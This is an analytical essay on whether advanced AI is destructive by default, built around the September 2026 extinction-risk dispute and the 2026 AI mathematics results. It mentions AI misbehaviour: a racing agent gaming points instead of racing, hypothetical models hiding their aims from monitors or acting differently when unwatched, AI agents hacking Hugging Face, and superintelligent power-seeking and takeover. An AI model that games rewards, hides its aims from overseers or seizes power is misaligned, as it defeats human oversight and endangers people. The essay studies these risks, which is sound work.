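# From current AI capabilities to human extinction: how to judge the argument that advanced AI is destructive by default

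## State the claim and separate its premises

The default-destructive assumption is the claim that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would destroy humanity unless something special prevents it. Its defenders developed the claim on mailing lists and group blogs in the 2000s, philosophers took it up in the 2010s, and it reached prime-time television in September 2026. Its defenders hold that an AI far more capable than people would pursue goals that nobody intended, and that humanity would not survive this. Many critics grant that AI is improving fast but answer that this does not show that anyone will die of it. They ask for the mechanism, meaning a stated account of how each step of the argument would cause the next.

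### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. He had spent three years there and at its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the posts that followed on X. Coxon wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. In a follow-up reported by NDTV,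 he wrote that the risk from present models is low and that he was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, reported that Coxon's post had drawn more than 150 million views within two days, but objected that it was vague and offered neither proof nor examples on which the public or regulators could act. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, asked how a motive plus superintelligence would lead to human extinction. The computer scientist Cal Newport doubted that AI agents running on language models could become superintelligent on their own, and in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* he called the capabilities of such models jagged and limited.

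Forlini, Newport and Marcus make different objections. Forlini wanted screenshots, emails and the names of executives who had ignored warnings. Coxon could have supplied all of these without making the case for extinction any stronger or weaker. Newport denies that the current approach to AI will lead to the dangerous kind. Only Marcus asks how AI would cause extinction.

Some critics also told reporters that the companies talk up the danger to raise their own valuations. That is hard to believe in Coxon's case, since Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon quit two months before any equity would have vested. We can weigh such facts by their likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A sincere person is far more likely than a marketer to give up the equity, but giving it up is only somewhat more likely if AI will kill everyone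 than if clever colleagues have talked one another into a mistake. Marcus similarly says that Coxon can testify to what people at the two companies think, but that some of the rest is speculation outside Coxon's expertise. Insiders see models before the public does, which makes them better witnesses on how capable AI is becoming than on what it would do to humanity.

### What the words cover

*Superintelligence* means AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. This wording comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (Menezes, 2016) quotes his definition of a superintelligence as any intellect whose cognitive performance is far above the human level "in virtually all domains of interest". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants this line of development stopped, uses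 a stricter definition. Its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* requires the system to substantially surpass humanity as a whole, not just each human, in all strategically relevant activities, including military ones. Superhuman skill at a few things satisfies neither definition. Coxon blurred this distinction in a post that PBS quoted, which predicted "superhuman systems that can hack anything", revolutionize any field and acquire real power, and cited as support the progress that everyone has seen in each of these domains. Such progress is some evidence that superintelligence is coming, but it does not establish that such a system will exist or that it will hold power.

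*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues ends its developers and users did not intend, whether or not it causes harm. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophical arguments, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) give a harmless example, a system that was supposed to win a boat-racing video game. Its designers rewarded it for points, so it steered in circles collecting them instead of racing. By contrast, Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, introduces alignment techniques as methods that could steer an AI's goals well enough to prevent it from killing everyone on Earth. That wording implies that any failure of alignment would kill everyone. Kraus corrects this later in the essay by observing that a misaligned superhuman AI still might not end the world, because intelligence and power are different things.

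*Takeover* means that AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) begins with the claim that by default "we lose control" of superhuman AI, with consequences grave enough to threaten humanity's survival. It concludes that "everyone dies" is an easy call. Most of the argument between these two claims concerns how people would lose a conflict. The main support for the step from losing to dying is an analogy with orangutans. People clear their forests without malice, and orangutans are in a desperate position but not extinct.

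*Disempowerment* means that humanity permanently loses its say over the future, whether or not people survive. A takeover would cause it, but so could a gradual loss of human influence in which no machine seizes power. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on overseeing AI systems more capable than their overseers, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". The words in parentheses could include a future in which people survive but decide nothing. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes those words but leaves them out of its headline.

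*Extinction* is the death of every human being. Newport's title turned Hubinger's "kill all humans" into a threat to kill "billions of people". That could still leave many survivors, since about 8.3 billion people are alive, even though the two phrases sound similar. The difference matters because a plague or a war could kill billions and then end, whereas extinction requires something that also reaches people in remote places and leaves no group able to recover.

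*Existential catastrophe* is the widest of these outcomes. It means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This definition is based on Bostrom's from 2002, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) quotes. Bostrom's covers any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Read strictly, this wording might count thriving machines as Earth-originating intelligent life, so the death of all humans would not automatically qualify. Defining the term by what happens to humanity avoids this problem. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017), a formal reconstruction of Bostrom's later argument, uses the narrower phrase "existential catastrophe, i.e. the extinction of human civilization", which leaves out a permanent and drastic loss of prospects without extinction.

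Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so the probability of existential catastrophe is only an upper limit on the probability of extinction. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI distinguished the two in his reply to Hubinger, saying he did not know his probability for "literal extinction" but thought humanity would be lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. Other people were less careful about both outcomes and dates. *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline and attributed the result to Coxon. Hubinger's estimate was for the decade ending in 2036, and Coxon's post about the end of the decade gave no percentage.

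### Three meanings of "by default"

A person who says that AI will kill everyone by default may mean that it will do so if nobody tries to prevent it. People are trying, so little about the actual future follows from that claim. Bales and colleagues discuss the reply that causing a catastrophe would be bad for business, so even companies that care only about profit have reason to invest in safety. This reply is enough to answer an argument that assumes nobody will try, but it leaves open whether the efforts will succeed.

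More often the phrase refers to what happens with present methods and efforts. MIRI, for example, says the alignment problem is "not on track" to be solved before companies build smarter-than-human AI, and so the default outcome is human extinction. The default-destructive assumption is a claim of this kind, with "something special" meaning anything well beyond what developers and governments now do. If methods improve, the default changes, so a claim that was true in 2025 may be false by 2028.

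The most likely outcome, all things considered, is a separate question because it also depends on whether anyone succeeds in building advanced AI, whether governments step in, and whether researchers find better methods in time.

Invented figures can show how much the three can differ. Suppose a superintelligence would have a 90% chance of killing everyone if its developers took no precautions, and a 60% chance if they used today's methods. Suppose also that there is a 25% chance that anyone builds one while methods still resemble today's, and that the danger is otherwise negligible. The overall chance of extinction is then 25% × 60% = 15%. A person with these beliefs can truthfully say that extinction is the default outcome in both conditional senses, and also that it will probably not happen. The risk once someone builds a superintelligence can also be higher than present efforts suggest,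 if competition leads companies to drop precautions they now take.

Real statements show the same spread. Elsewhere MIRI puts the chance of extinction above 90% "in the absence of an aggressive near-term policy response", so the figure assumes that governments do little. Alexander (2025), in *Book Review*, attributes to MIRI an estimate of about 95 to 99% without mentioning any condition. The two figures agree only if MIRI expects no such response. Alexander's own estimate is below 25%, yet he accepts much of the case for worry, including that nobody really understands how to give an AI specific goals. Hubinger's post of 9 September mixes two of the senses in three sentences. "Not clearly on track" describes present efforts, while "above 10%" is an all-things-considered estimate, compatible with thinking survival much more likely than extinction. Hubinger and Coxon said that extinction could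 happen, not that it was what to expect, and the weaker claim needs far less support.

### From "plausible" to "everyone dies"

The debate takes its vocabulary from a phrase in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In a chapter that asks whether the default outcome is doom, Bostrom called existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion, meaning a self-improving AI's rapid climb from modest abilities to superintelligence. This makes the outcome plausible but not certain, and a default that could be prevented. The outcome also depends on an intelligence explosion, which is itself only "a serious possibility" in Betz's reconstruction. The claim concerns existential catastrophe, not extinction in particular.

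Academic philosophers have mostly kept the argument's qualifications. Bales and colleagues split the worry into four questions: why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why that could lead to catastrophe, and why anyone would deploy such systems. They advise reading the answers as attempts to show plausibility, and describe people who think extinction is the default outcome as a "small but vocal contingent of pessimists".

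Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, belong to that contingent, and their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) omits most of the hedges. Kraus quotes their thesis that if any group anywhere builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like the present understanding of AI, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The condition about techniques is easy to overlook because the title omits it, but it makes the thesis a claim about present methods. How much "anything remotely like" covers is less clear. A broad reading includes every system that learns from data, while a narrow one might exclude the methods in use five years from now.

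The argument, in outline, is as follows. Engineers make a modern AI by letting an automatic process adjust billions of numbers until the outputs improve, rather than by writing it line by line. The system is therefore, in the book's phrase, "grown, not crafted", and nobody can tell from the numbers what its goals are. Training a system to succeed trains it to behave as though it wanted something, much as a chess engine behaves as though it wanted to win. The resulting wants will not be the ones developers intended, just as evolution selected people for survival and reproduction but they ended up craving ice cream. A superintelligence with strange wants would see little use in keeping humans around, and in a conflict with it humanity would fare like a cavalry regiment of 1825 against a modern army.

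In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* (2025), the journalist Kelsey Piper identifies three premises that Yudkowsky and Soares argue for and two that they mostly assume. They argue that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, that it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and that all existing plans to prevent this are doomed. They mostly assume that there is no near-term way to build a superintelligence without giving it the power to form long-term goals of its own, which rules out, for instance, one that is brilliant at answering questions and wants nothing further. They also mostly assume that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense.

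Piper readily accepts the premise about ability, reasoning that five-year-olds cannot outplan a parent. Both before and after reading the book, Piper was uncertain whether developers could shape an AI's wants so that it does not kill people. Piper agrees that alignment remains unsolved but argues that the book does not prove there is no time to learn from further signs. Piper thinks most of the intelligent disagreement is about the assumption that AI will have long-term goals, since people who are not afraid tend to imagine a much better ChatGPT rather than a new creature with plans. Piper still concludes that nobody should be building superintelligence, so it is possible to reject the book's certainty and keep most of its policy.

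In *More Was Possible*, Collier identifies another unstated assumption, that AI will jump quickly from below human level to far above it. If progress is gradual, developers get more than one try, and the book's claim that humanity has only one chance at the real test is much weaker. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier draft of the essay that the argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff, but Collier was not persuaded. There is good reason to agree with Collier on this narrow point. Lessons from weak systems might fail to carry over to strong ones even if progress were slow, but the book's claim that they almost certainly will fail is justified only if there is a sharp break somewhere.

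### The five premises

For everyone to die in the way that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, five things have to be true:

1. People will build AI far beyond human ability, and soon enough that present methods matter.
2. Its goals will conflict with human survival.
3. It will seek power.
4. It will be able to defeat humanity.
5. Everyone will then die.

Premise 1 combines a forecast that superintelligence will be built with an estimate of when, which people often forget. Yudkowsky and Soares say that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point". If that point is a century away, the faults of today's training methods prove little about it. In its briefing, MIRI says that it would not be surprised by superintelligence in two or five years, and would be surprised if it were still more than twenty years away. Duncan Sabien's *Deadly by Default*, a primer he wrote in a personal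 capacity while employed by MIRI, addresses the hope that people will stop in time. Every step towards a stronger system earns its makers money, so the people best placed to stop have the most reason to believe that it is too early to do so.

Premise 2 has three conditions, and misalignment is only one of them. The AI must have goals, a condition that Piper's assumption about question-answering systems bears on. Those goals must differ from what developers intended, and they must differ in a way that makes human survival an obstacle. The boat that circled for points does not meet this last condition, although its behavior did differ from what its developers intended.

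Premise 3 concerns power-seeking, which means acting to gain or keep control over resources, options or other agents. It usually rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means. In an example from Bales and colleagues, an AI whose only goal is to prove theorems could still use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers. Premise 3 supports the previous premise, because a goal that has nothing to do with people may threaten them only once an AI pursuing it seeks the land, energy and materials they depend on.

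Premise 4 is only about what an AI is able to do. It could be true of an AI wholly devoted to human welfare, and it could be false of a malicious AI that faced well-prepared defenders or rival AI systems.

Premise 5 covers the step from human defeat to human extinction. Collier reports wide agreement among AI safety advocates that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to take over the world, but calls the step to extinction "more controversial". Marcus has never seen a sophisticated account of that step.

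Two items on Piper's list are not numbered separately here. One, "All existing plans are doomed," is what "by default" means in the claim, so assessing each of premises 2 to 5 requires asking what present precautions would do. The other, whether to wait for more warning signs, is a question about what to do, and the answer could be no even if the chance of extinction were quite small.

Only premise 1 is a forecast. The other four are conditional, and they don't all depend on the same things. Premises 2 and 4 each assume that somebody has built the AI, but neither assumes the other. Premise 3 assumes an AI with goals, and the goals that matter to the argument are the ones in premise 2. Premise 5 assumes all the earlier premises. A person who doubts premise 1 can therefore accept the other four and still expect to live. Piper comes close to this in one passage, where she accepts the claim in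 the book's title but bets that current projects will produce systems that are superintelligent only in some respects. Newport's doubt about language-model agents also concerns only premise 1. Kraus assumes for the sake of argument that the AI is built and questions premises 2 and 4, asking how hard alignment is and whether a misaligned AI would win. Refuting any one premise blocks this argument but doesn't rule out every other disaster, since people could still use a perfectly obedient AI to kill one another.

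## Work out what surprising capabilities show

Premise 1 gains support each time AI does something that experts had thought it could not do. This happened repeatedly in 2026, above all in mathematics, and many people inferred that AI may kill us. Among them were 42 mathematicians who belong to the Royal Society, the United Kingdom's academy of sciences. Their letter is a good test of this inference because they know the evidence well and have no product to sell.

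### The letter of 16 September 2026

The 42 addressed their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* to the society's president. It begins by expressing "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI" and about what this means for humanity and civilisation. They say that none of them has any significant involvement with AI companies. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026) reported that they wanted the society to declare an emergency and that almost 200 researchers had signed within a day. Another 500 mathematicians later endorsed the letter, according to Luckhurst's *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (2026).

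The signatories' evidence comes from mathematics. They wrote that in three months the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic had gone from "around the level of a strong student" to solving several open research questions. Коваленко (2026), in *МАТЕМАТИКИ ГОВОРЯТЬ ПРО НАДЗВИЧАЙНУ ЗАГРОЗУ ВІД ШІ*, summarised the rest of their reasoning in Ukrainian. They think the models already match leading mathematicians in many areas and may well surpass them before long. They expect similarly fast progress in cybersecurity, autonomous weapons, the design of biological and chemical agents, and targeted disinformation. They conclude that nobody can dismiss the warnings as exaggeration, and that a society that waits until the harm is obvious will have waited too long. They propose neither a moratorium nor a particular plan for regulation.

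The Oxford mathematician Ben Green announced the letter on the blog of fellow mathematician Terence Tao, who supported it but could not sign because he had collaborated with AI companies. Many people suspected those companies of hype, and Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, answered that mathematicians "can see independently, and very clearly" that the speed of development is worrying. Their independent judgment is valuable, but it covers only the speed. They can check a proof without trusting OpenAI, but they have no similar way to check whether a superintelligence would want something that conflicts with human life. Luckhurst notes that the letter also followed warnings from inside the AI companies, which were not based on mathematics. The letter therefore adds strong expert testimony for premise 1, but none for premises 2 to 5.

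For "AI can do research mathematics" to lead to "AI may kill us", the skill has to extend to nearly all cognitive work, and premises 2 to 5 all have to hold. The signatories don't need all of this, because several of the dangers they list could come from people misusing an obedient AI. But misuse doesn't support the default-destructive assumption as Yudkowsky and Soares defend it. The signatories also conclude only that these warnings should be taken seriously, which requires far less evidence than the claim that AI will kill us.

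The Royal Society responded with a meeting on 29 October, which about 300 people attended in person and another 700 online. Its report, quoted in Number 10's *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), concerns how mathematicians carry out, understand and share research. Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (2026) covers a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, which is also about harm to mathematics. The declaration is easy to confuse with the letter because it came out only days earlier, but it isn't evidence of what the medallists think about extinction.

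### What the measures of capability leave out

The signatories mention a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds is one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. On 8 September, the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI published a proof that this can happen if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and it has passed a computer check. Howlett's *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* (2026) calls it the first Millennium Prize problem solved in 20 years and describes a murky origin involving both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The dispute over credit makes little difference to premise 1, since AI did much of the work on either account.

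In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture was that if a transformation built from polynomials stretches volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, then another polynomial transformation will undo it. Claude Fable's counterexample would fit in a tweet. Tao observed in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that it is very quick to verify but that brute force was highly unlikely to find it. We therefore can't attribute the result to the machine trying every possibility. In May, an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) covers that result too, but notes that such systems still have many shortcomings.

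A list of solved problems omits the ones that the models tried and failed to solve, and some mathematicians object that it also omits most of mathematics. When OpenAI released over 700 files of mathematics on 6 October, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM 2026) called the release a demonstration of power, not of scholarship. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that machines produce "a real but narrow part of mathematics", a residue of work whose purpose is human understanding. These objections may be good reasons to worry about mathematics, but they don't make AI less worrying, because a dangerous system would need correct results and wouldn't need anyone to understand them.

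More importantly, mathematics suits machines unusually well. A program can check a formal proof line by line, so thousands of agents can fail for days with little consequence, and their developers will still know when one succeeds. By contrast, an AI designing a virus would need laboratory experiments that take weeks, and one trying to manipulate a government might not get a second attempt.

So it is an error to treat skill in mathematics as skill in everything. The error is easy to recognise because the claim covers every field but the examples come from only one. Howlett mentions a startup whose slogan, "Solve math, solve everything", is a clear example. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was more careful, telling Howlett that mathematicians "may be the canary in the coal mine" for many other professions. That is a reason for people in those professions to check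 what AI can do in their own fields, though the results there may differ.

The fields the signatories list also differ in how closely they resemble mathematics. Cybersecurity is similar, because an attack either works or fails and an AI can try again within seconds. There is already some direct evidence of AI skill in this field. For example, BetaKit's *Are AI labs “gambling with our lives”?* (2026) mentions that a group of OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Biological weapons and disinformation resemble mathematics much less.

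Evidence from ordinary work is therefore useful. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, video and game development, and measures how often evaluators rate the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

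This is very fast progress on varied work, and it is harder to dismiss than the proof of a theorem. Still, a perfect score would not mean that an agent was superintelligent, since it would only have to match one competent freelancer on each job, after a client had specified it. The index also leaves out work that takes months and work that opponents are trying to thwart.

AI could also bring superintelligence closer by doing AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated from its own models' ratings that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These figures measure who leads the work, and the effect on speed could be much smaller than they suggest. Suppose Claude finished its 26% instantly, while the other tasks took as long as before and were done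 one after another. Research would then take 74% of the original time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. The rise over six months is more worrying than the level. If it continued, people would soon lead little of the work, though the remaining tasks may be the ones that AI finds hardest.

AI's effects on the economy have been slower. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports a finding by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

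Figures like these are weak evidence against premise 1, though sceptics often cite them. They depend on managers, reviewers and customers as well as AI, and firms take years to reorganise around a new tool. Small profits in 2026 are about what we should expect whether superintelligence is five years away or thirty. The figures do show that turning intelligence into power can be slow.

### A worked update

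Suppose that at the start of 2026 a reader thought there was a 20% chance of superintelligence within ten years, and a 20% chance of extinction if it came. Ignoring other ways AI might kill everyone, the reader's estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction was 20% × 20% = 4%. The reader then sees the year's surprising mathematical results, and judges such surprises four times as likely if superintelligence is near as if it is not.

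To update, we turn the probability into odds and multiply by the likelihood ratio. A chance of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 4 gives 4 to 4, or even odds, so the chance of superintelligence rises to 50%. The total rises to 50% × 20% = 10%.

Counting 1,000 imagined futures may make it easier to see why the other 20% doesn't change. Suppose the surprising results occur in 80% of the futures with superintelligence and in 20% of those without it, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4.

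| Future | At the start of 2026 | Those with the surprising results |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence comes and everyone dies | 40 | 32 |
| Superintelligence comes and people survive | 160 | 128 |
| No superintelligence within ten years | 800 | 160 |
| Total | 1,000 | 320 |

Of the 320 futures that remain, 160 (half) contain superintelligence and 32 (a tenth) end in extinction. But extinction still happens in one in five of the 160 futures with superintelligence, the same as before. Impressive theorems would precede a superintelligence that spares humanity just as often as one that doesn't, so they can't help us tell which kind is coming.

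Results in mathematics are evidence about extinction, though critics sometimes deny it. In the table, they occur in 80% of the futures that end in extinction and in only 30% of the rest, so they multiply the reader's total by two and a half. But such evidence can raise the total only to 20%, even if AI solved every open problem in mathematics tomorrow and the reader became certain that superintelligence was coming. To go higher, the reader would need a different kind of evidence.

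It is also easy to count the same surprise several times. Once one model has overturned a famous conjecture, the next such result is much less surprising, whether or not superintelligence is near, so its ratio should be much closer to 1. A reader who instead applied a ratio of 4 separately to the Erdős, Jacobian and Navier–Stokes results would multiply the odds by 64 and reach a 94% chance of superintelligence within ten years. Even a single factor of 4 may be too high, because AI might become superb at whatever a computer can check and remain mediocre at the rest. We would then see the same theorems without superintelligence following.

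### What would move the conditional figure

The conditional 20% covers premises 2 to 5 together. Evidence raises it if we would be more likely to see that evidence before a superintelligence that kills everyone than before one that people survive. Useful evidence would include whether models do what their developers intend when they believe nobody is watching, whether safety methods that work on one generation of models still work on the next, and whether defenders using AI keep up with attackers using AI.

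Suppose researchers learned to read a model's aims from its internal activity, and the technique kept working through several generations of stronger models. If such a success is a quarter as likely in the deadly futures as in the others, the conditional odds fall from 1 to 4 to 1 to 16, or about 6%. With a 50% chance of superintelligence, the total would be about 3%. That is lower than the reader's starting 4%, even though superintelligence has become much more likely. If the researchers instead found that models routinely hid their aims from such techniques, and this finding is four times as likely in the deadly futures, the conditional figure would rise to 50% and the total to 25%.

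The signatories of the letter have one good way to connect their evidence with the conditional figure, because they wrote about pace. Safety research takes time, so a superintelligence that arrives in three years is probably more dangerous than one that arrives in nine. Suppose extinction has a 30% chance if superintelligence comes in the first half of the decade and a 10% chance if it comes in the second half. If the two halves are equally likely, the average is the original 20%. If the surprising results make the first half three times as likely as the second, the average rises to 25%, and the total rises from 10% to 12.5%. So the theorems can change the conditional figure, but only a little on these numbers, and only when combined with a claim about how long safety research needs.

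Better mathematics might also make AI safer. Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal in the summer of 2026, immediately gave up mathematical research for AI safety, and has since founded an institute for mathematicians to work on the theory of AI safety. Gowers, who sits on the institute's advisory panel, reports in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that Tsimerman thinks an international treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more, especially in the short term.

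An expert may become more worried because they think superintelligence is more likely, because they expect a worse outcome if it comes, or both. Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that developers would make it safe. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". His words about timing concern the chance of superintelligence, and those about control concern what happens if it comes, but we can't tell from them how far his view of each has moved. He also warned that "most people could die", which falls short of extinction.

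### When a sceptical forecast fails

The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) reported that more than 150 professors backed the Leiden Declaration at the start of June 2026. The declaration warned governments not to "believe the hype" about AI's mathematical abilities. The Jacobian counterexample followed about seven weeks later. It was evidence against the declaration if read as a forecast of weak results, but it did not affect the declaration's concerns about credit and about plausible but false proofs.

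*AI in mathematics 2026* (2026), by a postdoctoral researcher in Madrid who volunteers for the campaign group PauseAI, emphasizes another such reversal. Mathematicians had said that AI could execute ideas but not decide direction, and seven weeks later a Fields medallist left academia for OpenAI on the day of the award. The medallist's new job shows at most what one very good mathematician expects, not that AI can decide direction.

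A sceptic's failed forecast does not prove that the sceptic's opponents are right. If someone said that AI could not do original mathematics before 2030, and it did so in 2026, we have learned that AI can do original mathematics. This makes it more likely that AI will kill everyone only to the extent that it is evidence for that claim. In the worked example, the probability rose from 4% to 10%. People who make this error tend to dwell on who was wrong and say little about what would have to be true for everyone to die. They also tend to forget the enthusiasts' failed forecasts. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outdo them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025.

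But defenders of the argument would do better to argue from the sceptics' failures that if AI keeps surprising us, we understand it poorly, so we shouldn't trust confident reassurance about it either.

The strength of this reply depends on what the reassurance was based on. Imagine a sceptic who is 80% sure that AI only recombines what people have written, and who infers from this that it will never do original mathematics or have dangerous aims. The sceptic thinks a very capable AI has only a 2% chance of killing everyone if this account is right. If it is wrong, the sceptic has no idea and says 50%. The sceptic's conditional figure is then 80% × 2% + 20% × 50%, or about 12%. The mathematical results are four times as likely if the account is wrong, so they lower the sceptic's confidence in it from 80% to 50% and raise the conditional figure to 26%.

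The theorems more than doubled this person's conditional figure because the failed forecast and the reassurance came from the same account of AI. Another sceptic might be reassured because they think nobody will give an AI the means to kill everyone. They may be mistaken, but no theorem is evidence against that belief.

Surprising capabilities also count against confident pessimists, though less strongly. Someone who understands AI too poorly to rule out disaster presumably can't be 95% sure of it either. But the results of 2026 did not refute Yudkowsky and Soares, who never said that AI would be bad at mathematics. The reply should lead a fair-minded sceptic to roughly the position Gowers now holds. He used to dismiss the danger with what he now calls layer-1 arguments, the ones that first come to mind and that others have long since answered. He has stopped doing so, but says he is "far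 too uncertain" to persuade anyone of a particular position.

### Tyler Cowen and Scott Alexander on uncertainty

In the spring of 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the economist Tyler Cowen and the blogger Scott Alexander argued about what to make of such uncertainty. On his blog, Marginal Revolution, Cowen compared AI to the printing press, whose consequences nobody could have foreseen. Every specific future, including extinction, is therefore unlikely, he said, and we should be agnostic about all of them. He also warned that people who keep reasoning about the distant future will talk themselves into pessimism, because it is easier to describe how everything ends than how a changed world would work. He concluded that we should go ahead with AI. Later that spring, on the podcast *EconTalk*, he asked for a formal model of how AI would cause extinction. He said that people who worry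 about climate change or pandemics have models that others can test against data, but that he could find none for extinction by AI after some twenty years of discussion.

Alexander had replied to the blog post within days. He accused Cowen of a "safe uncertainty fallacy", which is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He allowed that Cowen might have meant that things which kill all of humanity are extremely rare, so we need strong evidence before expecting one. He answered that if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, we would have no earlier starships from which to calculate a rate, and we would not find this reassuring. Alexander put the existential risk from AI at 33%, so he too thought that things would probably go well.

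Alexander is right that uncertainty doesn't imply safety. The improbability of each specific disaster doesn't help Cowen either. With twenty independent routes to extinction, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 18%. Going ahead is also a decision, and even a small probability of extinction can matter a great deal to that decision because so many lives are at stake. Gowers points out that cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

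But uncertainty doesn't imply danger either. We'd be alarmed by the starship because we'd know that somebody built it, that they can cross the space between stars, and that they have chosen to come here. AI's abilities and purposes, however, are in dispute.

Knowing nothing about the future doesn't give us a probability of extinction either, because the result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If I divide the future into extinction and survival, I might give each 50%. If I instead give each of five premises 50%, and assume for simplicity that they are independent, extinction gets about 3%. Starting from a default assumption isn't a reason to believe anything about AI. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, complained of "null hypothesis football", in which one person assumes that the risk is zero until somebody proves otherwise and another assumes that AI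 is risky until somebody proves it safe.

Cowen's request for a model is still reasonable, though the lack of one is only weak evidence of safety. Writing down even a crude model forces a person to decide whether a new theorem changes the chance of superintelligence, the chance that it would kill us, or both. You can't tell from a figure of 33% alone how they decided. The two probabilities can move in different directions, and Alexander's own estimate had fallen below 25% by 2025, even though AI had improved enormously over the previous two years.

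## Test whether training would give AI goals that conflict with human survival

Premise 2 is that a superintelligence would have goals that conflict with human survival. The evidence has to come from how developers train AI and what the trained models do, because theorems can't help test it.

### Whether AI has wants

Some people reject the premise at once because they think AI doesn't want anything. Gowers used to be one of them. In a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, recorded in January 2025 but never released, he mainly argued that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill us all, and he did not think it was clear that AI wanted anything.

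He has since answered himself. Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, quotes his definition of a want as "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims", with or without feelings. By this definition, a cat that scratches at the door wants to come in. Gowers puts the probability that AI has wants at "basically 100%". As Cheung sets it out, Gowers splits the chance of extinction into three factors:

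P(extinction) = P(W) × P(K | W) × P(A | K, W)

W means that AI has wants of any kind, K means that one of those wants is to kill us, and A means that AI is able to do so. The vertical bar means "given", so P(K | W) is the probability that AI wants to kill us if it has any wants.

This definition is so broad that the first factor is close to 1, which leaves the second in dispute. But the cat and a chess engine also satisfy the definition, so showing that AI has wants in this sense gives almost no support to the claim that it would want something deadly. K is also narrower than premise 2, which includes goals that would kill people only as a side effect.

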